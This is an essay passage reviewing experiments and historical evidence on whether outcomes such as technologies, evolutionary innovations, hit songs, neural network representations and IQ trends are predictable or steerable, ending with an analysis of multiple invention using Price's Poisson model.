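The psychologist François Osiurak and his colleagues in Lyon think understanding matters much more. They use "technical reasoning" to mean the ability to reason about the physical properties of objects, not necessarily in words, and to apply what one learns to new situations. Osiurak recalls in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* that they noticed a problem with the Lille test. It offered three answers, "wheel 1", "wheel 2" and "no difference", and the last was always wrong. Students who assumed that all three answers were equally common could have lost about a third of the marks.

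The Lyon group rebuilt the wheel and wrote two 24-question tests without the misleading option. They also tested a control group that had never used the wheel. This time understanding rose over the generations along with speed. In a 2022 follow-up, *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, they passed on only partial or degraded information. Wheels and understanding still improved, and the chains' solutions grew more alike. Blind copying doesn't easily explain this, since the participants had no complete design to copy.

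A third group ran the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 participants in 18 chains. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) again found that wheels got faster. Scores on the ten-pair test were unrelated to wheel speed, but the participants' written theories improved over the first four generations, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the original test measured the wrong skill, because participants had practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them.

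Their own measure also has a weakness, because each participant after the first inherited a theory and two working wheels, and could write a better theory by copying the old one or describing the better wheel. Good theories might therefore have resulted from fast wheels. Brain imaging calls for similar caution. *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others* found that brain areas linked to technical reasoning are active when people watch someone make a tool, but this doesn't show that the watcher needed those areas to learn.

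Some of the disagreement may come from differences in the objects studied. In a basket-making experiment, *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, people who had never made a basket planned and built one, which suggests that they were reasoning about causes. The researchers add that it is less plausible that people could work out how to make an object by examining it when its construction is hard to see. Derex and Boyd also stress how much time it takes to work things out alone. Even if one person could reinvent the Inuit kayak from driftwood and sealskin, surviving in the Arctic also takes warm clothes and harpoons, and nobody has time to reinvent them all. Derex (2026), in *Cumulative Culture*, still considers it an open question whether cumulative culture depends on causal reasoning or merely benefits from it.

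The wheels improved in all three laboratories, so a series of people can make a technique better than any of them could at first. This supports the view that no single mind designed most human technology, but it doesn't show how much each person understood.

### Twelve populations of bacteria

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life, erasing it and letting it run again. The bacterial study *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories* opens with his prediction that any replay would take a radically different path. Bacteria allow a small version of this test because they breed fast and survive freezing.

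In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from one ancestral strain. His laboratory kept them in identical flasks, moved part of each culture into fresh broth every day, and froze samples at intervals. All twelve populations came to grow faster than their ancestor in these conditions, by broadly similar amounts, so the reruns had similar outcomes if judged by fitness alone.

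The broth also contained plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't feed on when oxygen is present. After 15 years, cells in one population evolved the ability to use it (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018, *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*). Their descendants came to dominate that population and then diversified. After 30 years, the other eleven populations still could not use citrate.

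One success in twelve is hard to interpret. If every population had the same independent chance of evolving citrate use in that time, a 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from about 0.2% to 38%. The necessary mutation might be extremely rare, and one population happened to get it, or it might be fairly ordinary but work only in bacteria that already carry certain other mutations.

In 2008 Zachary Blount's team, which included Lenski, tested these explanations by thawing bacteria from different points in the successful population's history and letting them evolve again. If citrate use had required only a rare mutation, it should have returned about as often from early samples as from late ones. It returned more often from the later samples, so something in the population's earlier history had made it more likely to evolve.

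Biologists call this historical contingency, a term that causes confusion. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* distinguishes an unlikely event that nobody could predict from one that is quite likely once another has happened. Blount's replays are evidence for contingency in the second sense. The usual mechanism is epistasis, in which a mutation's effect depends on which others are present, so the order of mutations can matter. Leon and colleagues add that the population had to keep its potential for the change until competition within it subsided.

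Some microbiologists dispute the emphasis on contingency. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, defend earlier work in which their group selected directly for citrate use and obtained it much sooner. That result is a good reason not to call citrate use a freak event for the species. Although it doesn't explain why populations in identical flasks differed, it shows that changing what the environment selects for can make a rare outcome common. Bostrom's proposal to tax some activities and subsidise others relies on the same effect.

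How repeatable evolution looks also depends on what researchers measure. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* reports an experiment in which history affected the viruses' genes but not their traits. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* reports that history did affect a trait in bacteria, changing how strongly they came to express their genes for digesting lactose.

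Biologists who consider evolution predictable also cite cases outside the laboratory. One example in *Evolution* is the rotating motor that drives a microbe's flagellum, which bacteria and archaea evolved independently. Such cases show that evolution can reach a solution by more than one route. They are a poor guide to how often this happens, because they leave out lineages that never evolved the solution.

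### The same songs in eight worlds

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), the sociologists Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts and the mathematician Peter Dodds did with pop music roughly what Lenski had done with bacteria. They built a website where 14,341 participants, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

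Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Each world started with zero downloads. The researchers measured a song's quality, meaning its appeal to this audience, by its share of downloads among the participants who saw no counts.

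The researchers measured unpredictability as the difference in a song's market share between two worlds, averaged over all 28 pairs of worlds and then over the songs. For comparison, they randomly split the independent participants into two halves, and repeated this a thousand times. Songs' market shares differed more between the worlds than between these halves. Market shares were also more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, with popular songs more popular and unpopular ones less popular.

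The team ran the experiment twice. In the first run the songs appeared in a grid in random order, and in the second they appeared in each world in a list from most to least downloaded. The second layout made success more unequal and less predictable. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. A later version with 2,930 participants, whose backgrounds and tastes were quite different from those of the earlier participants, gave similar results.

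This is path dependence, the lasting effect of early events or choices on which option later prevails. A few early downloads attract later listeners, who add more downloads. Someone who saw only one world would probably explain its hits by their merits, and Salganik and colleagues note that this is why success looks predictable in retrospect. An observer of all eight worlds could predict that each would have a few big hits, but not which songs they would be.

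The researchers made the market more unequal by changing how the page displayed earlier choices, without picking the winners themselves. Whoever sets a market's rules may therefore be able to steer the general pattern even when nobody can foresee the particular result.

Salganik and colleagues warn that their market, unlike real ones, had no advertising, reviews or conversations between listeners, so they expect social influence to be much stronger in real markets. On the other hand, a song has no practical task to fail at, while a bridge design loses its early popularity if the bridge falls down. The results therefore probably apply best where several designs perform about equally well.

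### What separately trained networks share

Researchers can come close to rerunning machine learning by comparing neural networks. A network turns each input, such as a picture or sentence, into a long list of numbers called an internal representation. Researchers can give two networks the same inputs and check whether those with similar representations in one also have similar representations in the other.

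In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks with different training data and objectives are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality" (quoted in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, 2026). According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), the hypothesis rests on the idea that images and text are different projections of the same world. A photograph of a dog and a sentence about that dog both get their content from the same animal, so a network that gets good at either images or text should learn similar structure. If so, developers who think they are building very different systems may be converging on the same one.

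Some later findings are consistent with this. *Representing Beauty* (2025) describes work in which researchers translated one model's representations into another's without any matched examples to learn from. That should be impossible if the two arrangements shared only a few local resemblances.

Other evidence is harder to interpret because of a problem with how similarity is measured. Gröger and colleagues argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that making networks deeper or wider can raise their similarity scores even when they have not learned anything more alike. Wider networks have more dimensions in which items can line up by chance, and deeper ones give researchers more layers to search for the best match. Because larger models also tend to be more capable, this effect of size can look like models converging as they become more capable. *The Concept of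 Representation in ML* (2026) raises a similar concern, that spurious correlations could be mistaken for a shared understanding of reality.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) compared vision and language models and found that they still converged after a correction for chance. The relations between items matched, generally more closely in models with greater capacity, and the match extended beyond each item's nearest neighbours to the overall arrangement. The match became much weaker when the comparison required closer agreement on the actual distances.

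The results that cast the most doubt on convergence concern reasoning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Their representations were most similar in the layers that process the input, before the model settles on an answer. They were also most similar on hard problems, where the reasoning failed. Untrained networks were more similar to each other than trained ones were, so much of the similarity must come from their shared design, which engineers chose, rather than from the world. The researchers conclude that the models share a way of perceiving their inputs but not the process that turns perception into action.

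For steering, the difference between representation and behaviour matters more than the dispute over measurements. A developer can make two copies of a trained network, then train one to help with a dangerous request and the other to refuse it. Both copies need to recognise the request, so they can have similar representations and still behave in opposite ways.

Behaviour might also converge, for instance because developers copy each other's training methods or compete for the same customers. But regulators and buyers can affect this kind of convergence, and measurements of internal similarity can't show how strong it is.

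### From flasks and playlists to civilisations

General outcomes recur more reliably in these experiments than the particular forms they take. Bacteria become fitter, wheels get faster and every music market has hits, but citrate use and the winning songs vary. Evidence from neural networks suggests the same pattern but is less settled. Part of the pattern comes from how people describe the results, since two results are more likely to share a broad category than a narrow one. The word "roughly" makes Barnett and his co-founders' claim broad in this way. Machines that can do most work may emerge as reliably as fitness increased in Lenski's flasks, while their particular forms may vary as much as the winning songs.

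None of these systems is much like a civilisation. Högberg and colleagues note that participants in the wheel experiment are mostly Western students who spend half an hour at a screen, that their survival doesn't depend on the result, and that they can adjust the wheel but can't invent something else to replace it. The experiment therefore can't show how invention works.

Another difference is that Lenski's flasks and the eight music worlds could not influence each other, whereas modern societies trade, spy and copy. If the twelve populations had shared one flask, a single citrate user might have spread the ability through all of them. A connected world is therefore more likely to end up with any very useful technique, because only one group has to find it. It may also be more likely to settle everywhere on whichever version came first, as each music world did with its early favourites. Separate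 civilisations, such as those of the Americas and Eurasia before 1492, are closer to true reruns, but there have been very few of them.

These experiments also involved little coordination. Bacteria cannot anticipate anything, and the listeners had no way to meet, agree on rules or ban a song. The students in Lille came closer to acting together, since the researchers told them the task was collective and paid them partly for the next student's results. But they could only pass information down the chain, and the researchers had already set the goal. The reruns with bacteria and songs therefore measure how much outcomes vary when nobody coordinates, and do not establish an upper limit on what coordination could add.

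## How human intelligence has changed, with and without plans

Intelligence has evolved independently a few times in animals, and nobody planned it. The ancestors of birds and mammals split about 320 million years ago, yet ravens plan for the future and crows use tools. In Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), the neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün says that a bird with a 10-gram brain does pretty much the same as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram brain.

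Biologists long disagreed about whether birds and mammals inherited the necessary circuits from their common ancestor. Mammals reason with the neocortex, an outer part of the brain with six layers of neurons. Birds lack these layers. In 1969 the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten concluded that both groups had still inherited the circuits, because the wiring of the bird brain's dorsal ventricular ridge resembles that of the neocortex. A few decades later the anatomist Luis Puelles compared embryos, found that the two structures grow from different areas, and concluded that they had evolved separately.

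Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025) tracked when and where neurons form in chickens, mice and geckos. The mature circuits looked very similar, but their neurons formed at different times, in different orders and in different regions. A related study from Heidelberg found that birds and mammals have similar circuits made of different cell types. Both results favour separate evolution of these circuits, though from partly shared starting points. Birds and mammals share the neurons that silence other neurons, and some of the DNA that influences how these regions develop. Octopuses evolved more independently, since their last common ancestor with mammals was presumably a tiny marine worm.

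Flexible problem-solving has evolved several times, with different anatomy each time, much as Lenski's bacteria all became fitter through different mutations. But no bird or octopus has developed advanced technology, and these cases don't show that evolution tends to produce a technological species.

### Whether human-level intelligence was likely

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that the evolution of intelligent life was very unlikely. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) explains his reasoning and disputes it.

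The Earth was about 5 billion years old when humans appeared, and the Sun will burn steadily for a total of about 10 billion years. Carter assumed that the pace of biology has nothing to do with the lifespan of stars, so it is odd that the two numbers are so close. If intelligence usually took much less than 10 billion years to evolve, humans should have appeared on a much younger Earth. If it usually took about 10 billion years, the match with the Sun's lifespan would be a coincidence. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer than any star lasts, so it never evolves on most planets. On the few where it does, observers tend to appear late, as humans did.

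Carter attributed the long wait to "hard steps", essential transitions that each typically take longer than the time available. The chance of completing n such steps by time t grows roughly as t to the power n. On the planets that succeed, the last step comes on average n/(n + 1) of the way through the habitable period, which is halfway for one step, two-thirds for two and five-sixths for five. He settled on one or two such steps. Later models suggest that life on Earth, or at least most plant life, has only 1 to 1.9 billion years left. That would put humans 70 to 80% of the way through the habitable period, which fits two to four steps better. The most popular candidates for these steps are the origins of life, of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, of complex cells, of animals and of *Homo sapiens*.

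Each of these seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking them improbable. Mills and colleagues offer other explanations. A step may have happened several times, with all but one of the resulting lineages dying out. Their example is *Paulinella*, an amoeba that acquired the machinery for photosynthesis separately from plants, some 90 to 140 million years ago. Biologists know of only three such species, and if these had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not recognise their fossils as evidence of a separate origin. Alternatively, the first lineage to take a step may have prevented others from taking it. Humans may have done this if they drove the Neanderthals to extinction.

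The main question is whether anything could have delayed the evolution of humans if it was otherwise likely. Carter wrote that it was hard to think of a reason for such a delay. Mills and colleagues propose that the Earth's surface was uninhabitable for complex life until earlier organisms had changed it, for example by filling the air with oxygen. Humans would then have appeared about when conditions first allowed it. The researchers don't claim to have refuted Carter, and both accounts fit the evidence from the only planet we can examine. Even if they are right and something like humans was probable, no creature could have foreseen or arranged it.

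### A century of rising scores

Measurements do exist for populations with schools, ministries and laboratories. IQ tests have a relative scale. Testers set the average score in a reference sample at 100 and the standard deviation, the typical spread around the average, at 15 points. To see whether a population has changed, researchers compare how different generations score against the same reference sample.

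In the 1980s the political scientist James Flynn documented that later generations did better on IQ tests in one country after another. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined 271 samples covering almost four million people in 31 countries between 1909 and 2013. Overall scores rose by 0.28 points a year. Gains were 0.41 points a year on reasoning tests that require little knowledge and 0.21 on tests of knowledge such as vocabulary. Scores rose by about 0.72 points a year between the world wars but by only 0.21 during the Second World War, and the gains have shrunk in recent decades.

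Suggested causes of the rise in intelligence test scores include better nutrition, longer schooling, smaller families and less disease. Hegelund, Teasdale and colleagues (2021), in *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, examined military test records for more than 1.5 million Danish men. The average score rose from 100 for men born in 1940 to 108.9 for those born in 1980, while average height rose by 5 centimetres and median schooling from 9 years to 11. Changes in height, schooling and family size together statistically explained 99.6% of the differences in scores between birth years. This is weak evidence of cause and effect, because any two things that rise steadily for forty years will match closely, and the researchers warn against reading it that way.

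There is firmer evidence for one of these causes, schooling. Norway extended compulsory schooling by two years, and municipalities made the change at different times, mostly during the 1960s. In 2012 the economists Christian Brinch and Taryn Ann Galloway used these differences in timing to estimate that an extra year of school raised young men's IQ scores by 3.7 points.

### Why Norwegian scores fell

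Norwegian conscripts also provide the best-known evidence of a reversal. According to Reason's *People Are Getting Dumber*, their average IQ rose from 99.5 for men born in 1962 to 102.3 for those born in 1975, then fell to 99.4 for those born in 1989. Some researchers suspected that less able parents were having more children, and that better schools and food had hidden the effect until then.

In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), the economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg compared brothers to test whether scores were falling because a growing share of boys came from low-scoring families. If so, scores would not fall within families, since a boy does not inherit worse genes than his brother by being born later. But scores fell within families by an estimated 0.33 points a year, compared with 0.34 across families. In the earlier period, they had risen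 by 0.20 points a year within families and 0.18 across them.

The close match depends on corrections. Bratsberg (2019) explains in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* that a simpler method found a clear but substantially smaller decline within families. The figures matched after the researchers allowed for changes in how families treat later-born children, and for missing scores, which were more common among men with low-scoring brothers. Both methods found the same rise and fall, so genes are a poor explanation. The comparison also counts against any influence that brothers share equally, such as their parents' education, but it cannot show which change in their surroundings was responsible.

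Results elsewhere are mixed. In Denmark, average scores also fell for people born after 1980, but one point of the decline came in the year the army moved the test from paper to computer. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) found that Austrian scores were still rising between 2005 and 2018. It also notes that a decline reported in France disappeared when other researchers reanalysed the data and found that certain questions had become harder for the later group. For the United States, Winter, Trudel and Kaufman (2024), in *Wait, Where’s the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*, calculated a gain of only 1.2 points a decade from two samples of 186 and 98 people. A far larger analysis of 394,378 people over 13 years, described in ScienceAlert's *Are Americans Actually Getting Dumber?*, found signs of a decline.

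### What the tests measure

Average IQ scores rose by 0.28 points a year from 1909 to 2013, a total of 29 points. By the standards of 2013, the average person in 1909 would have had an IQ of about 71, close to the level at which American psychologists consider a diagnosis of intellectual disability. Hardly anyone believes that half the adults of 1909 had such a disability, since adults then ran farms, railways and governments. So whatever rose by 29 points must be narrower than the ability to manage one's life.

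People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the shared component general ability. In *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025) checked whether general ability had changed among Norwegian conscripts, who have taken the same test since 1954. Scores rose until 1993, mainly on pattern-completion puzzles, and then fell, mainly on arithmetic and word questions. The researchers concluded that neither trend reflected general ability. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* summarises work by other researchers, who blame the decline on calculators and an outdated word list, which can lower scores even if intelligence hasn't fallen.

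This is consistent with the comparison of brothers, because a change in the environment can alter particular skills without changing general ability. The latest attempt to combine the evidence, *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, draws on more than 3,000 score changes between 1909 and 2025. The trends range from a loss of 0.11 points a year to a gain of 0.30, depending on the skill. According to the paper, tests often do not measure quite the same thing in different generations, which limits what can be concluded from the trends.

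### Iodine in the salt

The thyroid gland needs iodine to make hormones that a child's brain depends on, especially before birth. In regions where soil and water contain little iodine, such as the Alps and the area around the American Great Lakes, many people used to develop goitre, a swollen thyroid. American producers began selling iodised salt in 1924 to prevent goitre, not to raise intelligence.

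In 2017 the economists James Feyrer, Dimitra Politi and David Weil estimated how iodised salt had affected intelligence in the United States. They compared men born before and after its introduction in 1924, in places with much goitre and places with little. They did not have the men's test scores from the Second World War, so they used assignment to the Army Air Forces, which took recruits with higher scores. They estimated that iodine raised IQ by about 15 points in the most deficient quarter of the population. Averaged over the whole country, that is nearly 4 points, or more than a decade of the Flynn effect. The estimate is indirect, but the pattern is hard to explain otherwise, since the gains were concentrated where iodine had been scarce. Iodised salt also increased thyroid-related deaths for some years, mostly among older people whose bodies had adapted to the shortage.

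In 1924, the influence on intelligence was accidental. It became steering once governments knew about it. At a United Nations summit in 1990, they set out to eliminate iodine deficiency, and one of their main reasons was to protect children's brains. Fewer than a fifth of the world's households used iodised salt at the time, and most do now.

### Breeding for intelligence

Animal breeders predict the result of selection with a simple equation:

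R = h² × S

In the breeder's equation, R = h²S, R is the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next. S, the selection differential, is how far the chosen parents are above the average of their own generation. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences parents pass on. If the heritability of IQ is 0.5 and parents average 2 points above the mean, their children will average 0.5 × 2 = 1 point above it. Over the same generation, about 27 years, a Flynn effect of 3 points a decade adds roughly 8 points.

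If IQ follows a normal distribution, a government would have to prevent about the lowest-scoring 6% of people from having children to raise the average IQ of parents even two points above the population average. It would have to repeat this in every generation to gain one point each time.

Francis Galton, a cousin of Charles Darwin, claimed in 1869 that careful marriages over several generations could produce a highly gifted race. In 1883 he coined the word "eugenics" for the programme. His followers in government mostly turned to preventing births. Indiana passed the first sterilisation law in 1907, and American states eventually sterilised more than 60,000 people. Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 under a law of 1933. In the best-known American case, the Supreme Court allowed Virginia in 1927 to sterilise Carrie Buck, whom the state had classed as feeble-minded after she became pregnant,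 by her own account through rape. Her daughter, whom officials had also called subnormal, later made her school's honour roll.

These programmes could not have done what their supporters promised even if officials had chosen their victims accurately. The 400,000 victims in Germany were about 0.6% of the population. Had they all been the lowest scorers in the country, the breeder's equation gives a gain of about an eighth of an IQ point. In fact, many of them had epilepsy or schizophrenia, or were simply poor.

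Many eugenicists thought that a single recessive gene caused feeble-mindedness, so a child had to inherit a copy from each parent to have the condition. If so, most copies would be in healthy carriers, who would not be sterilised. If one person in 100 had the condition and nobody with it ever had children, reducing it to one in 1,000 would take about 22 generations, or roughly 600 years. The British geneticist Reginald Punnett had published a calculation of this kind by 1917.

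The decline in intelligence that eugenicists feared did not show up in test scores. The psychologist Raymond Cattell tested ten-year-olds in Leicester in the 1930s and predicted that the next generation would do worse, because less able parents had larger families. When he tested the city's ten-year-olds thirteen years later, the average score had risen by about a point. Scores rose in countries with and without sterilisation laws, so the rise is not evidence that the laws worked. Eugenics controlled whether some people could have children, and harmed them terribly, but nobody has shown that it changed a population's intelligence.

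### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection works within a single family. A couple who use in vitro fertilisation usually have several embryos. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents can then pick the embryo with the highest score. Heritable gene editing, which many countries prohibit, would instead change the DNA itself.

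The expected gain depends on how many embryos there are and how well the score predicts IQ. Because embryos from one couple differ genetically about half as much as unrelated people do, a simple model gives:

gain ≈ 15 × √(r²/2) × m

Here r² is the share of IQ differences that the score explains, and m is how many standard deviations the best of n random draws lies above the average. If the score explains 5% of the differences, the best of five embryos is about 2.8 points above the average embryo and the best of ten about 3.6, so doubling the number of embryos adds less than a point. In 2019 the geneticist Shai Carmi and his colleagues estimated a gain of about 2.5 points with the technology of the time, with a wide range around that figure. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had calculated in 2014 that choosing the best of ten could add 11.5 points, but they assumed a far more accurate score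 than anyone has yet built.

Companies have begun selling rankings of embryos by predicted intelligence. In 2024 *The Guardian* reported that Heliospect Genomics was offering to rank up to 100 embryos for as much as $50,000, and that its managers spoke of gains of more than six IQ points. In 2025 Nucleus Genomics began charging about $6,000 for an embryo comparison that included IQ, and Herasight offered a similar service for up to $50,000.

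Geneticists object that polygenic scores predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers, because the scores partly reflect family circumstances. They are also less accurate for people without European ancestry, on whom there is less data. Some variants linked to high test scores or long schooling are also linked to a greater risk of certain psychiatric conditions, so parents may unintentionally select for that risk. The European Society of Human Genetics has called the use of polygenic scores on embryos unproven and unethical. Other critics fear that only the rich will have the option, or that it will make life harder for people with disabilities. The philosopher Julian Savulescu, by contrast, argues that parents ought to choose the child who can expect the best life. Defenders answer the objection about coercion by saying that the decision belongs to the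 parents, whereas eugenic laws left it to the state, but this doesn't address the objection about accuracy.

For now the effect on any population is tiny. If 3% of births involved selection and each of those children gained 2.5 points, the national average would rise by less than a tenth of a point. The effect could grow if many more couples used selection and the scores improved.

### How much of it was control

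Iodised salt comes closest to control. Governments could predict its effect, bring that effect about, and sustain it as long as they maintained the supply. When programmes lapsed in parts of the former Soviet Union in the 1990s, iodine deficiency returned. But iodised salt only corrects a deficiency, so it cannot keep raising intelligence once everyone has enough iodine.

During the twentieth century, people greatly influenced intelligence test scores, mostly through schools, food and medicine that they wanted for other reasons. No government set a level of intelligence for its population and held it there. Norway has tested most of its young men since the 1950s, and its researchers still disagree about why the scores fell.

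## Patterns in the record of invention

Inventors usually know what they want to achieve, unlike the populations whose test scores rose during the twentieth century. Anyone who thinks invention is inevitable therefore has to argue that somebody else would have reached the same result if the inventor had not. The main evidence for this is multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently make the same invention or finding.

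On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice describing an almost identical design. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently made aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it, a process smelters still use. Barnett and colleagues take such cases as evidence that technologies appear soon after they become possible, regardless of who is working on them.

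The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 cases of the same discovery being made independently in 1922, and Robert Merton later studied 264. Merton concluded that these multiple discoveries are the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made by only one person or group are the exceptions that need explaining. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he called discoveries "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem.

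### How often inventors coincide

A list of multiples can't show how common they are, because its compilers looked only for multiples. The economist Matt Clancy makes this objection in *How common is independent discovery?* A better method is to choose the inventions first and then look into each one's history.

In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter (2025) took about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 and checked whether more than one person had described a workable version, seriously tried to build it, or succeeded. He found some kind of multiple effort for 105 of them (55%). In 72 cases (38%), at least two efforts succeeded or came close. The rates did not clearly change over time or differ between types of invention, such as chemical and electrical. Both rates are high, but well short of the legal scholar Mark Lemley's claim in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that independent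 teams invent almost all significant new technologies at nearly the same time.

Researchers unknowingly duplicate each other's work much less often in ordinary research. Structural biologists deposit their models of proteins in a shared database before they publish, so the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein could see when two teams had unknowingly worked on the same protein. This happened for 2.9% of proteins. Disputes over who had invented something first affected only about 0.02% of patents at the American patent office, although this figure excludes inventors who never applied because they learned they were too late.

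Part of the difference is that important problems attract more people. In Hill and Stein's data, papers on proteins that several teams had solved received 26 citations over the next five years, compared with 17 for the rest. Clancy calculates how likely an idea is to remain unpublished if its discoverer drops out. If there is a 2 to 3% chance each year that someone else publishes it, there is a 54 to 67% chance that nobody will within 20 years. At 10% a year, that falls to 12%. He concludes that the central parts of human knowledge are robust but the more peripheral parts are not. Ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards are the most fragile, because few people are looking for them.

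### Shared knowledge and broad labels

Some apparent multiples are copies. Thomas Hancock developed his process for vulcanising rubber after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. Peter Durand's English patent for preserving food apparently covered the method of a Frenchman, Nicolas Appert. Potter left out efforts that seemed purely derivative, but he admits that he often had to trust the literature on whether inventors had worked independently.

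Even inventors who never hear of each other may have read the same journals. The First World War gives a rough test of how much this matters, because it cut many of the links between scientists on opposite sides. Citations to the other side's papers fell by 85% relative to their pre-war share. According to Clancy, the titles of papers from the two sides also grew less alike with each year of the war. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole fields that few Americans worked in. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis spent 20 years stuck on a problem of a kind that Soviet researchers had studied extensively. So inventors converge partly because they communicate, and they would probably converge less in a divided world.

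Broad labels also make different inventions count as multiples. Charles Parsons and Gustaf de Laval both invented steam turbines in the 1880s, but of different types. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes the historian Thomas Kuhn, who denied that the men credited with discovering the conservation of energy had simultaneously discovered it. He thought they had found separate pieces, which others later put together. Michaël Bikard, who compiled 10,927 pairs of "twin" scientific papers, writes in INSEAD Knowledge that some twins are more identical than others.

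Inventions are just as hard to date. The magazine Asterisk describes a "tech tree" of more than 1,550 inventions whose maker had to decide when the light-emitting diode appeared. A Soviet scientist had a working version in 1927, American companies reinvented it in 1962, and practical displays followed in 1968. The diode looks far ahead of its time if dated to 1927, but like a near-simultaneous invention by two companies if dated to 1962.

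### Apples and blindfolded pickers

Even if historians settled all these questions and multiples still turned out to be common, it wouldn't follow that few inventions could have failed to appear. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed why in 1963. He imagined a thousand blindfolded men each reaching at random for an apple on a tree with a thousand apples. Many would reach for the same apple as another man, yet more than a third of the apples would stay on the tree.

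The Poisson distribution describes this situation. If people make each possible invention μ times on average, independently and at random, the probability that they make a particular one exactly k times is:

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k ÷ k!

If a potential invention has an average of one inventor (μ = 1), the chance that nobody invents it is e^(−1), or about 36.8%. The chance of exactly one inventor is also 36.8%, and the chance of two or more is 26.4%. Historians can see only the 63.2% of inventions that somebody made, and about 42% of those (26.4 ÷ 63.2) would have two or more inventors.

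| Average times each possible invention is made | Never made | Made once | Made twice or more | Multiples as a share of those made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 69% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

Potter's 38% for successes and near-successes would correspond to an average of about 0.9, which implies that nobody made about 41% of the possible inventions, so invention would be far from inevitable. An average of three would bring it much closer to inevitable, but would require 84% of known inventions to be multiples.

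Price's model fits the old lists well. For a thousand possible discoveries with an average of one discoverer each, it predicts that 184 would have two discoverers, 61 three and 15 four. Merton's list had 179, 51 and 17. According to his *Select Publication Abstracts*, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton found that the model accounted for almost all the variation in Merton's list and in Ogburn and Thomas's. He concluded that scientific and technical progress is largely indeterminate, and that luck plays so big a part that the theories of the lone genius and of social inevitability are equally untenable.

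But nobody can count the discoveries that nobody has made, so the 37% figure comes entirely from the shape of the curve. The curve also fits poorly at the high end, where the model predicts fewer than one discovery with six or more discoverers and Merton counted 11.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found the same excess on a larger scale. They searched millions of papers for ones that had displaced an older work, using an index that compares three groups of later papers:

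D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) ÷ (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

Here Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but not its references, Nⱼ the number that cite both, and Nₖ the number that cite only the references. A high score means researchers have stopped citing the older work. Li and colleagues treated high-scoring papers as multiples if they shared the same most-cited reference. In this dataset, in Merton's and in two others, the number of co-discoverers had a long tail that a Poisson distribution does not produce.

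They nevertheless agree with Merton that breakthroughs are inevitable. Their data can't establish this, because they started from successful papers and so couldn't count breakthroughs that never happened. Some of their multiples also aren't independent. They count Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's 1953 paper on DNA as an independent proposal of the double helix, but James Watson and Francis Crick had used Franklin's X-ray data for theirs. The index can also miss real multiples. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) explains that if one of two simultaneous papers cites the other, the index treats later papers that cite both as a sign that the citing paper merely built on the other.

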